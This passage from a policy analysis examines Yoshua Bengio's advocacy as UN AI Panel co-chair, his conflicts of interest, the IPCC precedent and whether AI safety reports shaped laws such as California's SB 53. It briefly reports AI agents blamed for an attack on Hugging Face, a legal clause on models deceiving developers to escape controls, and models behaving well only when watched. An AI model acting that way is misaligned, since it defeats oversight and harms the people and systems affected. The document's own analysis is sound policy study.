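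CBS News didn't mention them in its introduction either when it interviewed him in November. *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* introduces him as a professor and as LawZero's co-president and scientific director. He went further than he had in New York. A licence would let development continue under conditions, but he now spoke of an urgent need to "stop this crazy advance" towards more capable systems, above all by using less computing power to train new ones. He said the Hugging Face attack had made him expect trouble earlier. He left open what kind of regulation should follow.

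| Occasion in 2026 | Example | Kind of statement | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, February | An international agreement is in every country's interest | Advocating | Chair, but speaking as a researcher |
| UN briefing, 1 July | Nothing technical guarantees that AI will follow instructions | Explaining | Co-chair of the UN Panel |
| Security Council, 23 September | License frontier AI and require insurance | Advocating | Co-chair of the UN Panel |
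| Open letter, 13 October | Disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet | Advocating | AI pioneer |
| CBS News, November | Stop building ever more capable systems | Advocating | Professor and head of LawZero |

Only at the Security Council did he advocate specific policies while the audience knew him by a panel's title.

### His other positions, and LawZero

*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a post on a personal newsletter, lists Bengio's official roles. Besides the UN Panel, they include the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act and a group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute. Since July 2025 he has also been on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. His last documented term as chair of the International AI Safety Report ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal, so Bengio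 may no longer have held that post when he spoke in New York.

Some of these roles come with funding. In April 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, the institute Bengio founded. It said it had not invited other bids because Bengio chaired the report and Mila could employ researchers who answered to him. Later the Alignment Project awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project that Bengio leads. The money covers LawZero's staff and overheads and is not a payment to him.

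The government told the House of Lords that the Alignment Project's advisory board has no part in choosing which projects get grants. It did not answer the part of the question about what interests board members had declared. Kahl treats this as a matter for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

LawZero gives Bengio a more direct interest in what he says in public. It aims to develop AI that is safe by design, and he told CBS News that it wants to show "there is a different way of training AIs". He compared today's models to drivers who slow down only where they spot a speed detector. If officials conclude that the big companies can't make their systems safe, LawZero's work looks more valuable. At the July briefing, he said the Panel's report highlighted a need for more research funding outside the leading companies. LawZero and Mila could both apply for such money.

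This doesn't make him insincere. He was warning about these dangers before he founded LawZero in 2025, and he most likely founded it because of them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who spoke at the same Council meeting, have far larger financial stakes in the outcome. Still, the Council might have liked to know about LawZero, which he did not name when he said he was "working toward" AI that stays under human control.

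His donors' interests are also hard to identify. LawZero's early backers included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who had also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN Panel also had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses.

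Both bodies have rules on openness about interests, but neither seems to have published a rule on what its chair may say in public. Kahl adds that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. Tucker and colleagues could not find this much detail in the Panel's July report. But unless the UN publishes the declarations, outsiders cannot tell what it decided about LawZero or whether recusal would apply to a speech.

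### Pachauri and the IPCC

The IPCC once had no such rule either. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired it from 2002 to 2015, urged people in 2008 to give up meat one day a week. The next year AFP asked him about a campaign to cut atmospheric carbon dioxide from almost 390 parts per million to 350. He answered that as chairman he could take no position, because the IPCC makes no recommendations, but that "as a human being" he fully supported the goal. Bengio made much the same distinction when speaking to Transformer.

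In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that its 2007 report had been wrong to say that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had used the phrase "voodoo science" to dismiss an Indian study that contradicted the claim. Critics also attacked him for advising banks and energy companies while he ran a research institute in Delhi. A KPMG audit found that the fees had gone to the institute and that he had not enriched himself.

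The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represents national academies of science, to review how the IPCC worked. *Climate Change Assessments* (2010) noted criticism of IPCC leaders for seeming to promote particular policies, and said that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility." It recommended guidelines on who may speak for the IPCC and how, a strict policy on conflicts of interest, and a limit of one assessment per chair.

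The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 and a communications strategy in 2012. Anyone who speaks for it should now present the findings of the approved reports and avoid statements that could be seen as advocacy. Its scientists may still campaign in their own names.

The reviewers' warning was a judgement unsupported by measurement. The IPCC also had troubles besides Pachauri's remarks. In November 2009, weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit disappointed almost everyone, someone published stolen emails between climate scientists. The glacier error followed. Nobody can say how much of the lost trust was due to Pachauri's opinions. Governments still approved the IPCC's next assessment and adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015.

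A chair's credibility matters more to the AI panels than it did to the IPCC. When critics attacked Pachauri, the IPCC could point out that every member government had accepted its summary. The authority of the AI reports depends on the reputation of the scientists who wrote them, and Bengio is by far the best known.

### Experiments on advocacy and trust

*Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) reports an experiment with 1,235 American adults. Each participant saw one of six versions, assigned at random, of a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest version only reported a finding, while others called for action in general terms or backed a specific policy. Participants then rated how credible the scientist was and how far they trusted climate scientists as a group.

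The scientist's credibility was high in five of the six versions, including the one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. It fell only when he argued for building more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between versions.

So what a scientist advocates may matter more than whether he advocates at all, although the experiment doesn't show why nuclear power was different. With only about 200 people per version, it could have missed a small loss of credibility. The scientist was also a stranger with only his own reputation at stake.

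*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) examines an endorsement by an institution, the scientific journal Nature, which backed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang told a randomly chosen part of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement, while the rest read about the journal's new design. All of them could then request Nature articles on COVID-19.

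News of the endorsement sharply reduced trust in Nature among Donald Trump's supporters and cut their requests for its articles by more than a third. It also lowered their trust in American scientists generally. Biden's supporters trusted the journal barely more than before, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

Bengio's speech was more like the posts in the first experiment, because it supported a policy, licensing AI, rather than a candidate. But he spoke under an institution's name, as Nature's editors did, and the subject is becoming partisan. The day before the speech, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejects "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. An American official loyal to Trump might react to Bengio's proposals much as Trump's supporters reacted to Nature's endorsement.

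Both experiments tested members of the American public, and neither varied the speaker's role. Testing that would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show officials the same speech with the speaker labelled "professor" or "co-chair of the UN Panel", with and without a sentence saying that he speaks for himself, and then ask how far they trust the Panel's report. No one yet knows how much the label affects that trust.

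### Should a chair campaign?

Few opponents of an AI law can refute a 220-page report, but any of them can say that its chair had made up his mind before the evidence came in. The charge works even if every sentence of the report is correct. Oweke argues that organisations linking science to policy depend on a balance between credibility and politics, and that they "lose authority and wither" without that balance.

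The United States voted against the Panel in February partly because it feared UN regulation. In September the Panel's co-chair asked the UN's most powerful body for binding rules. That request supports the American objection, although American diplomats don't seem to have cited it so far. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued for countries building their own expertise, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme". *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Indian Express, doesn't report him attacking Bengio or the Panel, and neither do the other press reports. The US opposed the Panel before the speech, so the speech can't be blamed for that opposition.

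Bengio's licensing proposal could also cause problems inside the Panel, whose members have to agree on a text. Some of them work for companies that would need the licences, and a member who disagrees with him about licensing might become more suspicious of his edits to a paragraph on risk.

The opposing view is that a scientist who sees a danger has a duty to say so. Bengio said at the July briefing that climate researchers had come to feel they had to get involved in policy. Three of the four people invited to address the Council in September ran AI companies. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* describes Bengio in a single sentence as the only voice from outside the industry, the Panel's co-chair and a leading advocate of AI safety. If he had kept to the evidence, the invited speakers' only policy proposals would have come from businesses that the policies would govern.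 Dario Amodei, for example, asked for common testing standards and international incident reports, which are milder than licensing.

This shows that somebody independent should have argued for strict rules, but not that it had to be the co-chair. Hinton and Russell hold similar views and chair neither panel. The reply is that the Council invites people for their titles as well as their arguments, and might not have invited a second computer scientist.

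Openness is a better defence against bias than silence. A chair who favours licensing but hides it still holds that view when he edits a draft. If he states it in public, readers can look for its influence on the report. Rudner asked for something close to this from scientists who make value judgements.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the Chair's views. Bengio's defenders can also point to this disclaimer, but it only covers attributing the report to Bengio. Readers also need to know not to attribute his speeches to a panel, and few people who hear a speech will have read the disclaimer anyway.

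On balance, Bengio can reasonably campaign, but he should have said in the Council speech that the Panel makes no recommendations and that the proposals were his own. Critics attacked Pachauri even though he said something similar, so this would not have silenced anyone determined to discount the Panel, but it would have helped fair-minded listeners. For a firmer separation, another member could brief governments on the Panel's behalf whenever Bengio intends to argue for a law.

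### California's SB 1047

The drawbacks of advocacy are easier to accept if it works. Bengio's support for SB 1047 is the clearest test of his influence as a campaigner. The bill would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. In August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill a bare minimum in a published letter. Bengio also defended it in Fortune. He had published the interim International AI Safety Report three months earlier.

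The legislature passed the bill at the end of August and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors had lobbied against it, and so had Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. Well-known scientists were divided, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University and Yann LeCun opposed it.

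Bengio's support was not enough to get the bill signed, and it is unclear whether it helped the bill get as far as it did. The state senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, so the August letter can't explain that majority. The governor could also find an eminent expert to support either decision, which weakens the influence of any one expert.

The campaign doesn't seem to have cost the report much. The US government still backed the first full edition in January 2025.

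### The EU code of practice

Bengio had far more influence over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but he had it by helping to lead the drafting rather than through public commentary. The AI Act required the code, which sets out how developers can meet their obligations under it. In September 2024 the European Commission named 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against the most serious risks. One of his two vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report.

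The experts produced three drafts of the code and published the final text in July 2025. During those months Bengio was also finishing a report that could not make recommendations, whereas the code is openly prescriptive. Developers of the most capable models who sign it promise to assess severe risks, use outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents. Most leading companies signed, though Meta refused. The European code that Bengio helped to write therefore already contained some of what he asked of the Security Council in 2026, but not licensing or compulsory insurance.

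The people who draft a document shape it, but the AI Act had already fixed the main duties, including risk assessment and incident reports, and the Commission ran the process. Other experts led the neighbouring groups, and nearly 1,000 participants, including the companies, commented on the drafts. Without a record of who proposed each clause, outsiders cannot tell what a different chair would have changed. At most, this shows that an appointment to draft rules gives a scientist more influence than an open letter does.

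### After the Security Council speech

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the Council meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. Governments' statements there can't be reactions to Bengio, because officials write such speeches in advance. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Shang and Tan report that Russia's representative said each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control.

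Two days after the speech, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, which resembles Bengio's demand for shared incident reports. But the Reuters report in The Times of Israel shows that the two governments were discussing the channel before he spoke, in preparation for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

Over 20 countries, led by Finland and Norway, have proposed mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency for frontier AI. IPS Journal complains that the Council should have considered their proposal, which suggests the proposal already existed. Bengio said he was encouraged by what many leaders had said that week, so he may have been following governments on this point.

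Other decisions went against him. In September, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. AFP describes the accord as a substitute for regulation. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. No government appears to have adopted licensing or compulsory insurance for frontier AI since the speech.

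The summer's incidents are the strongest rival to Bengio's influence as an explanation for everything governments did that autumn. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, says in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) that he called the meeting because of them. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation at the same meeting, and the Panel had published its brief two days before. With so many causes pushing governments in the same direction in one week, crediting Bengio with any later rule would require unusually direct evidence, such as a draft law that adopts his licensing proposal and names him as its source.

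## Whether the reports have changed policy

It is hard to show that a report led to a new law, because officials draw on many sources at once and rarely record which of them changed their minds. Researchers who study how governments use evidence therefore start by asking what kind of use people made of it.

### Three kinds of use

Carol Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, set out seven answers after years of work with the US government. Later researchers have mostly made do with three:

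- Instrumental use means that a finding leads to a decision, as when Brazilian mayors learned that reminder letters work and began to send them.
- Conceptual use means that research changes how officials understand a problem, whether or not they decide anything.
- Symbolic use means that someone cites research to defend a decision already taken, or points to a study in progress as a reason to wait.

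Showing instrumental use requires a decision that changed after the finding appeared, in the direction the finding suggested, with no better explanation for the change. Conceptual use shows up in officials' language, when they start sorting a problem into a report's categories or discussing a danger they used to ignore. Dates are the best evidence of symbolic use. If the decision came before the report, and removing the citation would change none of the law's provisions, the report probably did not influence the decision.

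Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, argue that people focus too much on instrumental use. They criticise the usual picture of a single official who starts with a question, searches for research, weighs it and applies it. Conaway, who has spent her career connecting research with policy, quotes Weiss's remark that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". She thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use.

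The AI panels can't make recommendations, so officials have none to carry out. If the panels have changed policy, they have probably done so mostly by changing how people describe the problem, which is the hardest kind of influence to prove.

A citation alone is weak evidence that a report influenced policy, because staff cite prominent reports whether or not they learned anything from them. Suppose the International AI Safety Report influenced a third of all bills on advanced AI, and staff cite it for nine in ten of those bills and six in ten of the others. Finding a citation then raises the probability of influence only from 33% to 43%. A copied sentence is better evidence, since two writers seldom write the same sentence by chance.

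### Documented uses

In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee considered SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the most advanced AI models. The first page of the staff analysis, *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), mentions critics who think the evidence is still too limited to justify regulation. The staff reply by quoting the passage on the evidence dilemma from the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, including its point that waiting "could leave society unprepared".

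This is mostly conceptual use, because the staff used the dilemma to organise the argument about the bill. It is also partly symbolic, because the bill already existed and deleting the quotation would not have changed any of its provisions. The quoted passage gives equal weight to the danger of acting too early, but the staff present it as something the report "has warned" and use it to answer opponents of regulation.

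The staff apparently relied at least partly on another document's summary of the International AI Safety Report, although their footnotes, which refer to pages between 16 and 177 of the report, suggest careful reading. They describe malicious risks as cases where people misuse "foundation models to deliberately cause harm", and those words also appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published a month earlier. The International AI Safety Report uses the term "general-purpose AI" instead of "foundation models". The staff's footnote still cites the International AI Safety Report, so anyone counting citations would record a direct use.

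The California report itself makes more substantial use of the international one, which it says it "build[s] directly upon". It borrows a definition of artificial general intelligence, a list of what current models can and can't do, and the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It also uses the evidence dilemma, to which Bengio's team recommended no solution, to argue for rules that produce more evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents.

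It is hard to tell how much of this came from reading the international report. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the California report, have also worked on the international one. Bommasani belonged to its writing group, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace credits Singer with work on the 2026 edition. Bengio reviewed the California draft. Bommasani had already argued for incident reporting elsewhere, so he may have started with that conclusion and used the dilemma to introduce it.

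The international report seems to have had a small, indirect effect on one law. The California report uses it to identify risks with "unclear but growing evidence", among them "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Wiener quoted those words in support of his bill, and the findings in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) list the same three dangers in the same order. The findings omit large-scale effects on jobs, which came first in the California report's list. The statute refers twice to the California report or the group behind it but never names the International AI Safety Report.

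Experts at a closed meeting in July 2026 also linked the bill's incident reporting to both reports, according to a Brookings summary that doesn't name the speakers. Some participants said that the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. That would be a notable conceptual use of the report, since China nominated an adviser to it. But the summary doesn't identify the law, and engineers distinguished attacks from accidents long before the report existed, so Chinese drafters could have arrived at similar categories on their own.

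The same participants thought that the two panels' reports had helped bring views of AI risk closer together. They also credited the UN Panel with giving the United Nations an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as building countries' capacity. These are impressions from people who attend many meetings about AI governance, but such people are well placed to notice a change in how governments talk.

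A government can add its own recommendation when it summarises a policy-neutral report, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources did. The department states on its website that the 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations. It then outlines the possible paths for AI up to 2030 and concludes that they highlight "a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risks. That conclusion is sensible, but it is the department's own. Since the page announces no decision, this is conceptual use at most.

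### From the California report to SB 53

The California report had two advantages over the one by Bengio's team. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested it, and it could recommend what kind of rules a state should adopt. Its advice was cautious, though. It endorsed no particular bill and offered eight principles for lawmakers to consider.

Legislators used the report directly in a bill within weeks of its publication on 17 June 2025. By 8 July, Wiener's bill required large developers to publish their safety plans, and he said he had drawn on the report's recommendations. The Assembly committee then proposed amendments based on more of those recommendations, including yearly third-party audits from 2030. Newsom signed the bill into law on 29 September.

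| What the California report favoured | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices and tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model |
| Reports of harmful incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
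| Protection for whistleblowers | The law protects employees who work on such incidents, but not contractors |
| Evaluation by third parties, with legal protection for the evaluators | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators. The law doesn't oblige them to use any, and gives evaluators no special protection |
| Thresholds that governments can update or replace | A state department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them |

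Several of the legislature's findings repeat the California report's principles almost word for word, with small differences. The report calls "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" key instruments for transparency, but the corresponding sentence in the law omits third-party evaluations.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September, legislators made concessions to satisfy opponents. They dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. The report influenced which measures legislators considered, but they settled which ones to keep through bargaining. The central duty that survived, publishing a safety framework, was one the major developers had already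 taken on voluntarily.

One of the cuts has looked more important since July 2026. The July 2025 version counted losing control of a model as a critical safety incident if it caused death, injury or damage to property. The signed law counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't appear to have injured anyone, so a company's duty to report a similar attack would probably depend on another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. That clause applies only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether an attack meets those conditions.

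California might have passed a similar law without the report. The report mentions that Illinois and New York were already considering bills on published safety protocols and annual third-party audits. SB 1047, a year before SB 53, had also gone further. The report probably mattered most to Newsom. When he vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* links that complaint to the creation of the working group. He would have found it awkward to reject a bill that followed the principles of experts he had asked for advice.

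A less flattering reading is that Newsom commissioned the study to soften the veto. Ordering research to put off a decision is a familiar form of symbolic use. If that was his aim, he gained one year. The report may also have helped opponents of strict rules, because it gave legislators a respectable reason to settle for transparency instead of the safeguards that SB 1047 would have required developers to build in. These readings are compatible, and different people can use a single report in all three ways.

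Any influence the California report had has since spread to other states, though many of the legislators there may not have read either report. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical to SB 53, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, and seven other states have introduced similar bills, with sponsors from both parties.

### Reports compared with incidents

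The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that policy tends to change when public attention to a problem coincides with a ready solution and a favourable political mood. On this account, an attack such as the one on Hugging Face can explain why a government acts in a given month. A report that has been available for half a year can't explain the timing, but it may have supplied the options or the terms that the government used.

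To test this, it helps to compare what governments did after the incidents with what they were already considering:

| Action after July 2026 | Date | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|
| California's legislature approved SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks | 31 August | The California report had favoured third-party evaluation, and SB 53 had briefly required audits |
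| The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | 25 September | Incident sharing was part of the AI discussions at the G7 summit in June |
| Six US technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | 29 September | A draft bill in the US House of Representatives contained third-party checks |
| An official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating AI companies | 30 September | The investigation itself |

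The FTC investigation should not count as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, at least not at first, even though news of it came out during the crisis. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

SB 813 is the most interesting case for tracing a report's influence, because it provides for independent assessment, which is close to what legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier. They approved the bill after the July incidents, which may have won it votes. But the incidents did not produce the idea, since its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, had introduced the bill in early 2025, before the final California report. When it passed, he gave another reason for it, saying that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety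 risks* (2026).

The situation is similar at the federal level. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the House draft, which would require developers to disclose information about their models and submit to third-party checks, according to ML Strategies, a government-relations firm. The White House accord also provides for outside auditors. That resemblance doesn't show where the idea came from, because companies have used auditors for well over a century and policymakers could have proposed them without reading an AI report.

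The incidents also seem to have changed the timing of federal action more than the approach. Two days before the House draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Brookings notes that the order is voluntary and explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. The September accord is voluntary too. After a summer of incidents and two international reports, the administration had still not adopted compulsory rules.

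Over the same summer, the European Union postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by 16 months. This is weak evidence that the reports lack influence, because those rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while the International AI Safety Report now concentrates on risks from the most advanced AI systems. But the delay does show that growing scientific concern about AI doesn't automatically lead to faster regulation.

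Politicians also tend to justify policy with events rather than assessments. In July 2026 a committee of the House of Commons urged ministers to make Britain less dependent on foreign AI. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports that the committee cited recent American restrictions on access as an example of the danger. The covering letter to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Internationale AI strategie* (2026), dated two days after the UN Panel's report, opens with recent advanced models and a papal encyclical on AI. An opening paragraph shows what ministers expect members of parliament to care about, but it is poor evidence of what their officials read.

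For that reason, counting public mentions would understate the reports' influence. An incident is easy to name in a speech, while a minister who has spent two years absorbing the idea of loss of control may have forgotten where it came from. Incidents also need interpreting. Brookings' summary of the July meeting describes the Hugging Face breach as the work of "OpenAI researchers testing prerelease models". METR's investigation, published a month later, attributed it to the AI agents. A legislator who accepts the first description might want stricter rules for laboratory staff, while one who accepts the second might ask whether the company could control its agents. An official who had read the International AI Safety Report's section on loss of control would at least know to ask which description was correct.

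Interviews with the people who draft laws could separate these causes better than published documents can. Researchers could ask them which passages they copied, what earlier drafts contained and what they would have written without the report. Researchers could also survey officials before and after a new edition to test whether their views changed. Simply comparing countries that nominate advisers with countries that don't would be less useful, because governments that nominate advisers probably took AI risk more seriously to begin with.

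### The Montreal Protocol and the duty to review

Almost nobody in government has a legal duty to read either panel's work. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, imposes a duty of this kind. Under Article 6, member countries must assess the treaty's controls at least every four years "on the basis of available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information". They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, so that the evidence is ready in time for the decision.

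The treaty originally required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The first panels reported in 1989. The following year, governments agreed to phase out those CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Another article made this easier by letting governments tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, with the change binding every member without each parliament having to ratify it.

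Article 6 was only one reason governments tightened the limits. British scientists had caused alarm in 1985 by reporting an ozone hole over Antarctica, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The article ensures that governments regularly consider the evidence at a meeting where they can change the rules, but it doesn't oblige them to tighten any limit.

The UN Panel's reports go to the Global Dialogue, which has no controls on AI to review because governments have not agreed on any. Participants in the Brookings discussion also pointed out that the Panel has a three-year remit, while the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue. Unless states extend the Dialogue, the Panel could still be writing reports after its main audience has stopped meeting.

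The EU's AI Act comes closer. It lets the European Commission change the compute threshold for the most capable models without a new law, and it lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. That panel is separate from both international reports.

California has the nearest equivalent to Article 6. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to update three of SB 53's definitions. The definitions are meant to reflect "technological developments, scientific literature, and widely accepted national and international standards". SB 53 doesn't name any report, but the International AI Safety Report is an obvious place to look for the scientific literature.

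The review is weaker than the Montreal Protocol's in two ways. It covers only which models and companies the law applies to, not what they have to do. The department also can't change anything itself. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, much as the Protocol's members can adjust a limit, but legislators removed that power along with the audits.

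Even so, the first review will be an unusually clear test of the International AI Safety Report's influence. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the report warns that such thresholds can miss capable models. If the department cites that warning in recommending a different measure and the legislature then amends the law, that will be a documented case of instrumental use.
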